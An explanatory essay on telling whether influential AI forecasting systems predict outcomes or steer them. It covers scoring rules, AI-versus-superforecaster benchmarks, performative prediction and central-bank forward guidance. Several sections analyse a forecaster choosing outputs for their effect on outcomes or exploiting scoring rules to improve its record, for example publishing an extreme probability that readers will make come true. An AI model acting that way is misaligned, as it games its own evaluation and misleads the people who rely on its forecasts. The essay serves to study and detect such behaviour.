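# How to tell whether an influential AI forecaster predicts events or steers them

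## What influential AI forecasters are and why their accuracy is ambiguous

An AI forecaster is a computer system that answers questions about the future. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, does the reasoning, and the developer adds search tools and a fixed research procedure. The questions are narrow and have a deadline, such as "Will OpenAI file for a stock-market listing before 15 March?" or "How many cars will Tesla deliver this quarter?" The system answers the first kind with a probability and the second with a range of possible values, usually with written reasons.

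An AI forecaster is influential when its outputs reach people or systems that can change the outcome. A rain forecast may lead people to carry umbrellas, but it does not change the weather, so a good record is evidence of foresight and little else. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. A good record of predicting bank failures could therefore equally be evidence of foresight or of the forecasts' effect on depositors, because the record would look the same in both cases.

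### How the systems produce a number

Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, describes a session with a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch. Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents (further runs of the model, each with its own research task) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it returned 7%, with 212 sources, for $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. Nobody can grade these answers before 2040, so for now their agreement shows only that the three forecasters use similar reasoning.

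Metaculus, a platform where people publish forecasts and are scored on them, runs much simpler bots that all use one prompt. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview and includes the question, the exact criteria for settling it, a summary of recent news and the date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder to put extra weight on the status quo, since the world mostly changes slowly.

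Stronger systems surround the model with more software, which developers call scaffolding. Cassi AI's scaffolding splits a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, runs several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, estimates that good scaffolding helps as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Prize-winning bots in the autumn 2025 tournament made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for other bots.

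### Scoring a probability

One outcome cannot refute a forecast of 80%. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts and average. The commonest score is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 0.8:

event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

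Someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 every time.

Take the simplest case, in which the event has some probability q and nothing the forecaster publishes can alter q. A forecaster who reports p then has an expected loss of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so an honest report scores best. A scoring rule with that property is called *proper*. The logarithmic score, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper. Using the plain distance between forecast and outcome as the penalty is not proper. If q is 0.7, an honest forecaster's average penalty under the distance rule is 0.42, while a forecaster who exaggerates to 100% has an average penalty of 0.30.

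The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the randomness in the event itself. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.0475 for an event with a 95% probability, and skill cannot reduce it as long as q is fixed.

Evaluators also check calibration, which means checking whether events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time. An analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* checked the calibration of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone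 which days are more likely to be wet. Developers can also improve calibration fairly easily after the fact by fitting a curve to a bot's past errors and using it to adjust new forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this step lowered the Brier loss of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

### How accurate the systems are in late 2026

AI forecasters are usually measured against human ones. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to collect checkable predictions from political and economic experts, who did barely better than chance. The economist Tim Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that Tetlock later found a small group of people with real skill, the "superforecasters".

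Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, the main public comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Half the questions in each round come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on events and the price works as a probability). Software generates the other half from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflict.

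*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that, in the benchmark's first results, the strongest models did about as well as members of the public and significantly worse than superforecasters. A year later, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier loss of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. A linear extrapolation of the trend had models matching superforecasters in November 2026.

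AI systems may have matched superforecasters sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically separate several systems from the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results do not establish a difference in accuracy, but they do not rule one out either, particularly at 0.14.

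By the autumn, Harford reported, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and unmodified language models just over 61. Perfect foresight would score 100 and always answering 50% would score 50, so even the best forecasters, human or AI, are far from perfect. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier loss), so 68.9 corresponds to a loss of about 0.097 and 62.8 to about 0.138.

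The humans and the AI systems answered different questions, which weakens the comparison. The superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions in every round. The institute corrects for difficulty but concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 baseline recorded individuals who worked largely alone, though superforecasters do better when they discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its point about teams is fair.

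The market questions raise a different doubt, because ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than that price. None demonstrably beat it after correction for 527 simultaneous tests. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the price, scoring about five points higher than it did. For most entries, then, a respectable score on market questions depends heavily on the forecasts of others, which the price already reflects.

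Metaculus avoids the mismatch of questions by having its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same ones in the same season. It hides the professionals' answers so that the bots cannot copy them. In spring 2026, the team of top bots scored 1.25 points per question lower than the professionals over 99 questions (95% confidence interval for the difference: −4.87 to 2.37). A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the gap narrowed to 0.26 points in the summer, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

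The platform also runs the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament of around fifty questions.

| 2026 Cup | Result |
|---|---|
| Spring | Humans first and second, Preseen's system third |
| Summer | AI systems first and second |
| Autumn | Runs until 1 January 2027 |

In July the Metaculus community gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten, but on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first. de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reported those standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and compared the Cups to exhibition matches. The Cups have so few questions that luck plays a large part in the results. Metaculus opened the autumn Cup on 28 August.

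On ordinary questions with short deadlines, the best AI systems and the best humans are now too close to rank. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions, which have the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" No study yet shows how well AI systems handle truly causal questions. An influential forecaster would have to answer a causal question to allow for its own effect, because it would need to work out what would happen if it published 70% instead of 40%.

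### Who uses the forecasts

Human superforecasters are slow and expensive, so institutions have reserved them for a few important questions. AI forecasts that cost $8 and take five minutes could reach a much larger audience. FutureSearch lets anyone sign up, and Preseen posts some forecasts on public pages, including one on the 2026 Senate race in Michigan.

Most customers seem to come from finance. Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of Preseen, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of Mantic, said that customers already use its system for trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for how its sector might be regulated, and has worked for the British government. FutureSearch's cofounder described customers who want help choosing which medical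 treatments to fund. Governments and medical funders can affect the outcomes they receive forecasts about. If a funder reads that a treatment will probably fail and therefore declines to pay for the trial, failure becomes more likely.

The forecasting firms also trade. Preseen says its founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and FutureSearch claims to beat the stock market by 25%. A firm that trades on its own forecasts has a financial stake in the outcome, and may be able to influence it through its trades as well as its forecasts.

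The reach of influential AI forecasters is poorly documented. Most of the public evidence is founders describing their own customers, without counts of users or decisions. The most direct statement about actual effects is Shevlane's comment on financial markets: "I think it's probably already having a small impact." Shevlane has reason to promote the product, but also knows who the customers are. The claim is plausible, but nobody has quantified the impact.

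Influence probably explains little of the tournament results, since a bot's entry in a Metaculus contest is unlikely to change how many cars Tesla delivers. The results are decent evidence that the systems have foresight, subject to the reservation about copied prices. But almost nobody acts on tournament forecasts, so the results do not automatically apply where hedge funds and ministries do act on forecasts.

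### Forecasts that change their outcomes

A video platform might use a model to forecast which new videos will pass a million views, then put the likely winners on its front page. Suppose that 30% of a certain group of videos would pass the mark without promotion, and 90% would with it. If the platform promotes them, a model that gives each one a 90% chance is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier loss is 0.09. If the platform had ignored the forecasts, the best possible forecast would have been 30%, with a loss of 0.21. The loss is 0.12 lower even though the model has no better information about the videos. The self-fulfilling forecasts raised q, the probability that a video passes the mark, and so lowered q(1 − q), the part of the loss that forecasting skill alone can't reduce.

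A traffic app can produce the opposite, a self-defeating forecast. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a jam on a bridge tomorrow morning, and the app announces this. Drivers take other roads, and the chance drops to 20%. The app's expected loss is now 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, even though its estimate was exactly right before the announcement and its users got to work on time. Influence can therefore make a forecaster's record look better or worse than its skill warrants.

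Economists encountered this problem long before AI existed. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928), the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that public economic forecasts defeat themselves. If merchants believe that a slump will come in the autumn, they cut their orders in the summer, and the slump comes early or in another form. The forecaster might try to allow for this reaction, but the merchants would then react to the revised forecast, which would need revising again. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty, where each has to guess what the other expects him to do, and concluded that the revisions would never end. Economists showed in the 1950s that they can end, at a forecast that stays correct after everyone has reacted to it, but forecasters are still part of the system they study when the people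 in it read their forecasts.

In "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948), the essay that made the phrase common, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described how a belief can bring about the event it predicts. In his example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Merton applied the term only to beliefs that were false at the start, and he warned that the prophet could cite the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. An AI forecaster can have a similar effect without starting from a false belief. It may give an event a defensible 60% chance, and its readers may then act in ways that raise the chance to 90%.

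Like Merton's prophet, a forecaster whose predictions come true may have helped cause the events, and an accuracy record can't show whether this happened. Suppose a forecaster publishes a hundred forecasts of 90%, and ninety come true. Perhaps all ninety events would have happened anyway. Perhaps only sixty would have, or only thirty, as with the promoted videos, and the rest happened because people acted on the forecasts. In every case the calibration is perfect and the Brier loss is 0.09. A thousand more forecasts of the same kind would not help, because each would show only what happens after publication. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator needs evidence about what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast, or if people had seen a different one.

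## Define what the evaluation measures

Someone who asks whether a forecaster predicts events or steers them is asking three things at once. Did publishing the forecast change the outcome? Did that change improve the forecaster's score? And did the forecaster choose its output because of the effect it would have? *Influence* is the causal effect of a forecast on its outcome, and *steering* is accuracy gained through influence. A forecaster *aims at influence* when it chooses an output because of what that output will do to the outcome. The answers can differ even in simple cases:

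| Case | Outcome changed? | Score improved? | Aimed at influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform promotes the videos that a model expects to do well | Yes | Yes | No |
| A traffic app reports a likely jam and drivers avoid the bridge | Yes | No | No |
| A forecaster exaggerates the risk of famine to attract aid, and the aid prevents it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A forecaster picks a number because its readers will make it come true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
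| A forecaster exaggerates the risk of famine and nobody reacts | No | No | Yes |

Steering always involves influence, but it need not involve any aim. Finding out what a forecaster aims at takes tests of its own.

The evaluator also has to specify which outcome counts. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes two cases that look the same to an observer. Suppose doctors predict that a patient in a coma will not recover, withdraw life support for that reason, and the patient dies. If the patient would otherwise have lived, the prophecy was "transformative", because it changed whether the patient died. If the patient would have died anyway, it was only "operative", because it changed just how the death came about. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how such cases affect medical knowledge. A wrong prediction can stay hidden when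 acting on it causes the death that the doctors predicted.

An AI forecaster might predict that a company will go bankrupt by December. The company's lenders read the forecast and call in their loans in June, which bankrupts it. Without the forecast, the company would have run out of cash in October. The forecast brought the bankruptcy forward by four months but had no effect on the scored outcome, which is whether the company goes bankrupt by December.

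### Learning and steering

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the loss of such a model into two parts:

loss after deployment = loss under existing conditions + change in loss caused by deployment.

In their notation, D(φ) is the data that the world produces while an old model φ is in use, and D(θ) is the data that it produces once a new model θ is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data D. The equation is then

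Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A model can get a low loss in two ways. It can fit the world as it already is, which is called learning, or it can push the world into a state that its predictions fit better, which is called steering.

For a single forecast, the existing conditions are those that hold when the forecast is *sealed*: someone records it at a fixed time and keeps it from everyone who could act on it until the outcome is known. The equation becomes

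published loss = sealed loss + (published loss − sealed loss),

and the forecaster has steered if influence makes the bracket negative.

Suppose a forecaster gives a merger a probability of 0.80. If the forecast stays sealed, the merger has a probability of 0.60. If the forecaster publishes it, shareholders gain confidence and the probability rises to 0.78. Split as before into the squared gap and the randomness of the event, the expected Brier loss is:

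sealed: (0.80 − 0.60)² + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28
published: (0.80 − 0.78)² + 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.0004 + 0.1716 = 0.172

Publishing the forecast lowers the loss by 0.108. Of this, 0.0396 comes from the outcome moving towards the forecast. The other 0.0684 comes from the outcome becoming more certain and does not depend on how close the forecast was.

The arithmetic simplifies. For a forecast p, publication lowers the expected loss by

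(published probability − sealed probability) × (2p − 1),

which here is 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108. A forecast of exactly 0.5 can therefore gain nothing from its influence, however large, and forecasts near 0 or 1 gain the most. A forecast can even gain while becoming a worse description of the event. If the sealed probability were 0.80 and publication raised it to 0.95, the forecast of 0.80 would go from exactly right to 15 points too low, yet its expected loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.07. The logarithmic score follows the same pattern, with ln(p/(1 − p)) in place of 2p − 1.

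Both losses have to be calculated for the same forecast. A forecaster that knows its forecast will stay sealed may report 0.60 instead of 0.80, for an expected loss of 0.24. Subtracting 0.172 from 0.24 would mix the effect of publication with the effect of reporting a different number. A forecaster that reports 0.80 may have foreseen the shareholders' reaction and tried to state the probability that would hold after publication, so the sealed loss of 0.28 does not prove that it misjudged the merger.

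The evaluator must also state what else stays in place while the forecast is sealed. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's equation, the existing conditions include the effects the old model is already having on the world. If a forecaster has published weekly odds on the merger since January, sealing this week's odds measures only the effect of this week's update. The effects of earlier updates remain in the baseline, where they appear as learning rather than steering.

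### Two worlds with the same track record

In another hypothetical world, such mergers have a probability of 0.78 whether or not anyone reads the forecast. A forecaster that publishes 0.80 on many of them sees about 78% go through and has an expected loss of 0.172, the same results as in the world where shareholders react. If the mergers are independent, the pairs of forecast and outcome have the same distribution in both worlds, so an evaluator can't distinguish the worlds using any statistic computed from those pairs. The sealed loss is 0.28 where shareholders react and 0.172 where they don't, but a forecaster that publishes everything leaves no sealed forecasts to score.

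*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical version. A patient's outcome equals a known characteristic X, plus the treatment dose times its effect per unit, plus noise. In one world, past doctors gave an average dose of 1, and each unit improved the outcome by 1. In the other, the average dose was −1 (one unit below some reference level), and each unit worsened the outcome by 1. The average dose times the effect per unit is 1 in both worlds, so records of characteristics and outcomes look identical, and the prediction X + 1 is perfectly calibrated in both. But an extra unit of treatment helps patients in the first world and harms them in the second.

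In the same example, this ambiguity can lead a perfectly rational doctor to make a patient worse off. A doctor who is wrong about the average past dose infers from the calibrated prediction that the treatment is harmful, and withdraws it. Telling the doctor the true average dose is enough to prevent the mistake. In an evaluation of a forecaster, publishing a forecast corresponds to giving the treatment, and the missing information is how the record came about, especially which forecasts reached an audience. Past records sometimes contain this information by accident, but using them requires further assumptions.

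### Forecasts that stay correct once published

An evaluator may not be able to detect a forecaster's influence by looking for poor calibration. By 1954, economists had reason to doubt that influence would spoil calibration. That year, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, challenged Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts defeat themselves.

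Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's argument uses a response function R(p), the probability of the event when the published forecast is p. A forecast is correct after publication if p = R(p), which makes it a *fixed point*. The theorem that such a forecast exists assumes only that R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so the difference R(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero, and the forecast is correct wherever the difference is zero.

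In the merger example, let R(p) = 0.30 + 0.6p, which gives 0.78 for a forecast of 0.80. A forecaster that starts at 0.60 and keeps revising to allow for the reaction to its latest number gets 0.66, then 0.696, then about 0.718, so Morgenstern's endless revisions converge to 0.75. A forecast of 0.75 is exactly right once published, but much of its accuracy still comes from influence, since its expected loss is 0.2625 if sealed and 0.1875 if published.

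The fixed point does not give the best score. With this R, publishing 1.00 would raise the probability of the merger to 0.90 and cut the expected loss to 0.10, although the forecast would be ten points too high. Researchers call a forecast *performatively stable* if the data that follow its publication give no reason to change it, and *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would have a lower loss after publication. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that in general neither property implies the other. Finding out what real forecasters aim at includes finding out whether they learn to exploit scoring rules in this way.

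There can also be several fixed points. If a forecaster gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors may stay calm, and 5% may be correct. If it gives the same bank a 90% chance, they may rush to withdraw their money, and 90% may be correct too. Calibration then gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the 5% forecast, under which the bank would probably survive.

Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a wave of infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. Every possible forecast is wrong, because a forecast above 50% guarantees that no wave comes and a forecast of 50% or less guarantees that a wave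 does come.

### Calibration is no evidence against steering

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster that randomises can be calibrated however its forecasts affect outcomes. The 1954 theorem established only that a correct forecast exists, but Perdomo showed how to find calibrated forecasts efficiently without knowing the response function or assuming that it is continuous.

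Before each forecast, the algorithm adds up its earlier errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases that resemble the new one and to earlier forecasts close to the number under consideration. It then looks for a number at which the weighted errors cancel, and forecasts 0 or 1 if they all have the same sign. After n rounds, the finished forecaster applies one of its n past rules, drawn at random, to each new case. Its calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as when forecasts have no influence on outcomes.

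In the Covid example, such a forecaster could switch at random between 50% and slightly above 50%. About half of its forecasts would trigger distancing and prevent a wave, and a wave would follow the rest. An auditor who rounds forecasts to the nearest percentage point would find that waves followed half of the 50% forecasts, which is perfect calibration, even though the forecaster's random choice determined each outcome.

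This kind of calibration does not require foresight. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys the wider family of algorithms, which make predictions by correcting past errors instead of working out what will happen. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw only the resulting data might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was "just a great predictor".

Calibration also doesn't guarantee a good score. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely when the forecast is higher. A forecaster that randomizes between 50% and a number just above it is calibrated in the same sense as before, but its expected loss is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Publishing 0% or 100% would give a loss of 0.01. An evaluator should therefore expect good calibration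 after publication from a competent forecaster whether it has no influence or a great deal.

Calibration is informative about influence if the same forecasts are calibrated both when sealed and when published. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result in medicine. If a model is calibrated on historical patients and stays calibrated after doctors start to base treatment on it, then either its use did not change treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. The same prediction can match the probability before and after only if that probability stayed the same. In the merger example, the forecast of 0.75 matches the published probability but not the sealed one of 0.60, and that mismatch would reveal the influence.

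The theorem covers a simple setting with two kinds of patient, so it must be applied with care to a general forecaster, whose 80% forecasts concern many different questions. Publication could make some of those events more likely and others less likely while their average probability stayed at 80%, so an evaluator should also check calibration within groups of similar questions.

### Warnings that work look inaccurate

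An evaluator who relies on the track record can also make the opposite mistake and condemn a forecaster whose warnings did some good. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) discusses the early warning systems that American school districts use to find students who may not graduate. If the system correctly identifies a student at high risk and the school provides help that works, such as tutoring, the student graduates and the prediction looks wrong. Someone who compared only published forecasts with outcomes would conclude that the system greatly exaggerates risk, and might switch it off.

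A good score can hide harm in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts earlier death for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit. Those patients die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, and the model's predictions separate the groups at least as well as before.

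They measure success by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. They consider four situations, depending on whether the outcome is desirable and whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one. A rise in the AUC after deployment means harm in two of these situations and benefit in the other two. An evaluator therefore needs to know the earlier treatment policy and whether the outcome is desirable to tell from the direction of the change whether patients are better off.

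Such errors can last. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body if a model gives them less than a 10% chance of survival. Survival among the excluded patients may then fall because they no longer receive the treatment. If the machines improve, nobody will notice that these patients could now benefit, because none of them are being treated with one.

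### Whether influence is a fault

Perdomo regards influence as desirable, since people predict disease to cure it and poverty to relieve it. Kim and Perdomo treat forecasting and steering as separate goals, each with its own loss. A forecasting loss, such as the squared error, rewards accuracy whether or not the student graduates. Their steering loss is 1 − y, where y is 1 if the student graduates, and it takes no account of the forecast's accuracy. They use "steering" for pushing outcomes in a desirable direction, while Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use it for pushing outcomes toward the forecast, which makes the forecast more accurate. The successful tutoring is steering in Kim and Perdomo's sense, but it pushed the outcome away from the forecast, which is the opposite of steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense. An evaluator who wants to explain a track record needs Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's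 sense.

Kim and Perdomo prove that the same model can support good decisions for both goals, provided it estimates how likely the outcome is under each possible decision. Their algorithm learns such a model from data with randomly assigned decisions.

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue against both seeking self-confirming forecasts and choosing forecasts for their good effects. Their first objection starts from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, in which those with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors used a model trained on these data to send low-risk patients home, more asthmatics would die and the forecasts would be wrong. A forecaster who wanted only to be right could instead predict a moderate risk for asthmatics, leading doctors to give them a moderate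 level of care that made the prediction come true. The forecasts would be accurate, but asthmatics would be worse off than under the old policy.

One objection to choosing forecasts for their effects uses an invented example. An employment office in Graz reserves training places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. The modellers want more women to get places, so they label more women as moderate risks. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted. They suspect that the scores are too low and start to favour people labelled low-risk, who are more often men. The modellers had assumed that caseworkers would keep responding to scores in the same way, but manipulating the scores changed how they responded.

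Zezulka and Genin want modellers to predict what will happen under each available decision. A caseworker who is told "this worker will probably stay unemployed" needs to know whether that means "unless you help" or "whatever you do". Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, report a similar dissatisfaction from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who thinks that welcoming a prediction's influence can let values undermine the model's credibility, while cancelling that influence out gives up its benefits.

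The Graz argument is persuasive against covert influence, where a number no longer means what its readers think it does. It is much weaker against an honest flood warning, because readers know the warning is meant to make them leave. Influence is therefore not a fault in itself, and an evaluator can measure it without first deciding whether it was welcome.

Which loss matters depends on how the customer will use the forecast. A hedge fund that buys a forecast for private use needs to know the sealed loss, because nobody else will see the forecast and act in ways that help it come true. A wholesaler deciding how much to stock based on a public forecast can rely on the published loss, as long as the public keeps reacting the same way.

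## Work out how a forecast could change the outcome

To judge whether the public will keep reacting to a forecast in the same way, the wholesaler needs to know why people react to it. An evaluator needs to know this too, because different reasons for reacting leave different evidence.

Central banks have long faced this problem, because they forecast economies that they also move. The US Federal Reserve, for example, steers the interest rate that banks charge each other for overnight loans. Chehal and Trehan (2009), in *Talking about Tomorrow's Monetary Policy Today*, explain that the overnight rate itself matters little for most economic decisions, but that the path people expect it to take matters because it influences long-term interest rates today. A central bank's prediction of two years of low rates can therefore lower long-term rates. If the overnight rate does stay low, the bank may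 have foreseen a weak economy, or it may have kept the rate low because it had said it would.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Economists call a central bank's statements about its future policy *forward guidance*. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) distinguished two kinds in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*. *Delphic* guidance forecasts the economy and what the bank will probably do about it. *Odyssean* guidance publicly commits the bank to a future action, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. A Delphic statement can be perfectly clear. Campbell and colleagues explicitly reject the sense of "ambiguous", although Econs' *Odysseus, Oracle, and Central banks* explains the name by the ambiguity of the oracle at Delphi.

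Their presentation slides, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, put the distinction into one equation:

interest rate = usual response to economic conditions + deviation from the usual response.

Delphic guidance tells people about the first term, and Odyssean guidance promises a deviation.

By January 2012, the Federal Reserve had kept its interest rate near zero for three years and could hardly cut it further. Its policy committee announced that it expected exceptionally low rates until at least "late 2014". On a Delphic reading, the committee expected nearly three more years of weakness and planned to respond as usual. On an Odyssean reading, it was promising to keep rates at zero even after a recovery would normally have called for an increase, to create a boom. A manager who believed the first reading might postpone building a factory, while one who believed the second might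 start at once. Charles Evans, one of the paper's four authors, attended the committee's meetings, but the paper uses only public information, as an outside evaluator would have to.

The Federal Reserve's record does not show whether it was keeping promises about interest rates or following habits. Campbell and colleagues estimated a rule linking its interest rate to economic conditions between 1996 and 2007. The rate that markets expected a year ahead typically differed from the rule's by only 9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The public had learned the habits of the Fed's rate-setting committee, which also signalled most of its departures from them at least three months ahead. Campbell and colleagues call this "observationally equivalent" to commitment, because a bank that reliably does what everyone expects leaves the same record in either case.

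The difference shows when the promised action no longer suits the bank. A promise of low rates works by encouraging people to spend now. Once the economy recovers, the bank has already had that benefit and would rather raise rates to contain inflation. A bank that follows its habits will raise them, while a committed bank will wait. To find a commitment in a track record, an evaluator therefore has to look for occasions when keeping it went against the bank's interests.

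The meaning of "late 2014" remains disputed. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) simulated the American economy from 2009 to 2014 without any Odyssean guidance. They concluded that from late 2011 such guidance had raised economic activity and moved inflation closer to its target. This supports the Odyssean reading, but the result depends on their model of the economy. In *Forward Guidance and Expectation Formation*, Sutherland read thirty years of statements from eight central banks and found that only the banks of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Sweden had ever clearly committed themselves. Sutherland classifies statements by what the bank intended, while most studies infer a commitment from how markets reacted. The market's view matters more for evaluating influence, because people act on what they think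 the bank has promised.

### The Bank of Canada's promise

The Bank of Canada (2009) provides the clearest example of a commitment. On 21 April 2009 it cut its policy rate to 0.25% and committed to holding it there until the end of June 2010, provided the inflation outlook allowed. It said it wanted to "influence rates at longer maturities", and it backed the promise by offering six- and twelve-month loans at rates between 0.25% and 0.5%. But the same press release forecast a deeper recession than before, with the economy shrinking by 3% that year, so even this promise came with new information about the economy.

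The policy rate that markets expected a year ahead fell by more than half that day, while its American equivalent did not. Chehal and Trehan found that the Canadian rate began to climb again the next day. On 5 June, one day after the Bank had repeated its promise, the expected rate jumped by more than half a percentage point. Canadian unemployment had just come out worse than expected, but good US employment figures had pushed up American rates. By the end of June, markets expected an increase of about half a point before the promise expired. Traders may have doubted the promise, or believed it and expected inflation to release the Bank from it. Chehal and Trehan saw little lasting difference between the effects of this promise and those of the Federal Reserve's vaguer promise of low rates for "an extended period".

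That comparison does not account for how inflation and unemployment would have moved Canadian rates without the promise. *Evaluating the Effect of the Bank of Canada's Conditional Commitment Policy* (He, 2010) fitted a statistical model to data from before the announcement and projected it forward. Canadian one-year rates averaged 76 basis points below the projection, while US rates averaged 21 below theirs. A second version used the latest figures each month, including the previous month's already low interest rate, and the Canadian gap shrank to about 18 basis points. Neither result is statistically strong, and the model could not isolate the effect of the promise when it used a different measure of inflation.

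Sutherland found, across many announcements, that a change in guidance moved professional forecasters' predictions of short-term rates a year ahead by about 5 basis points in the intended direction. An explicit commitment added about 15 basis points, but that estimate uses only commitments from Canada and Sweden. When Sutherland included those that Australia and New Zealand made at the start of the pandemic, the added effect fell to about 4 basis points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

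Officials were more confident. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, told legislators that the promise had lowered short-term yields and kept them anchored. Popiel estimates that unconventional monetary policy raised Canadian output by 0.23% a month on average while the promise was in force, but this estimate does not isolate the promise's effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that the promise lowered interest rates somewhat, but nobody has measured well by how much.

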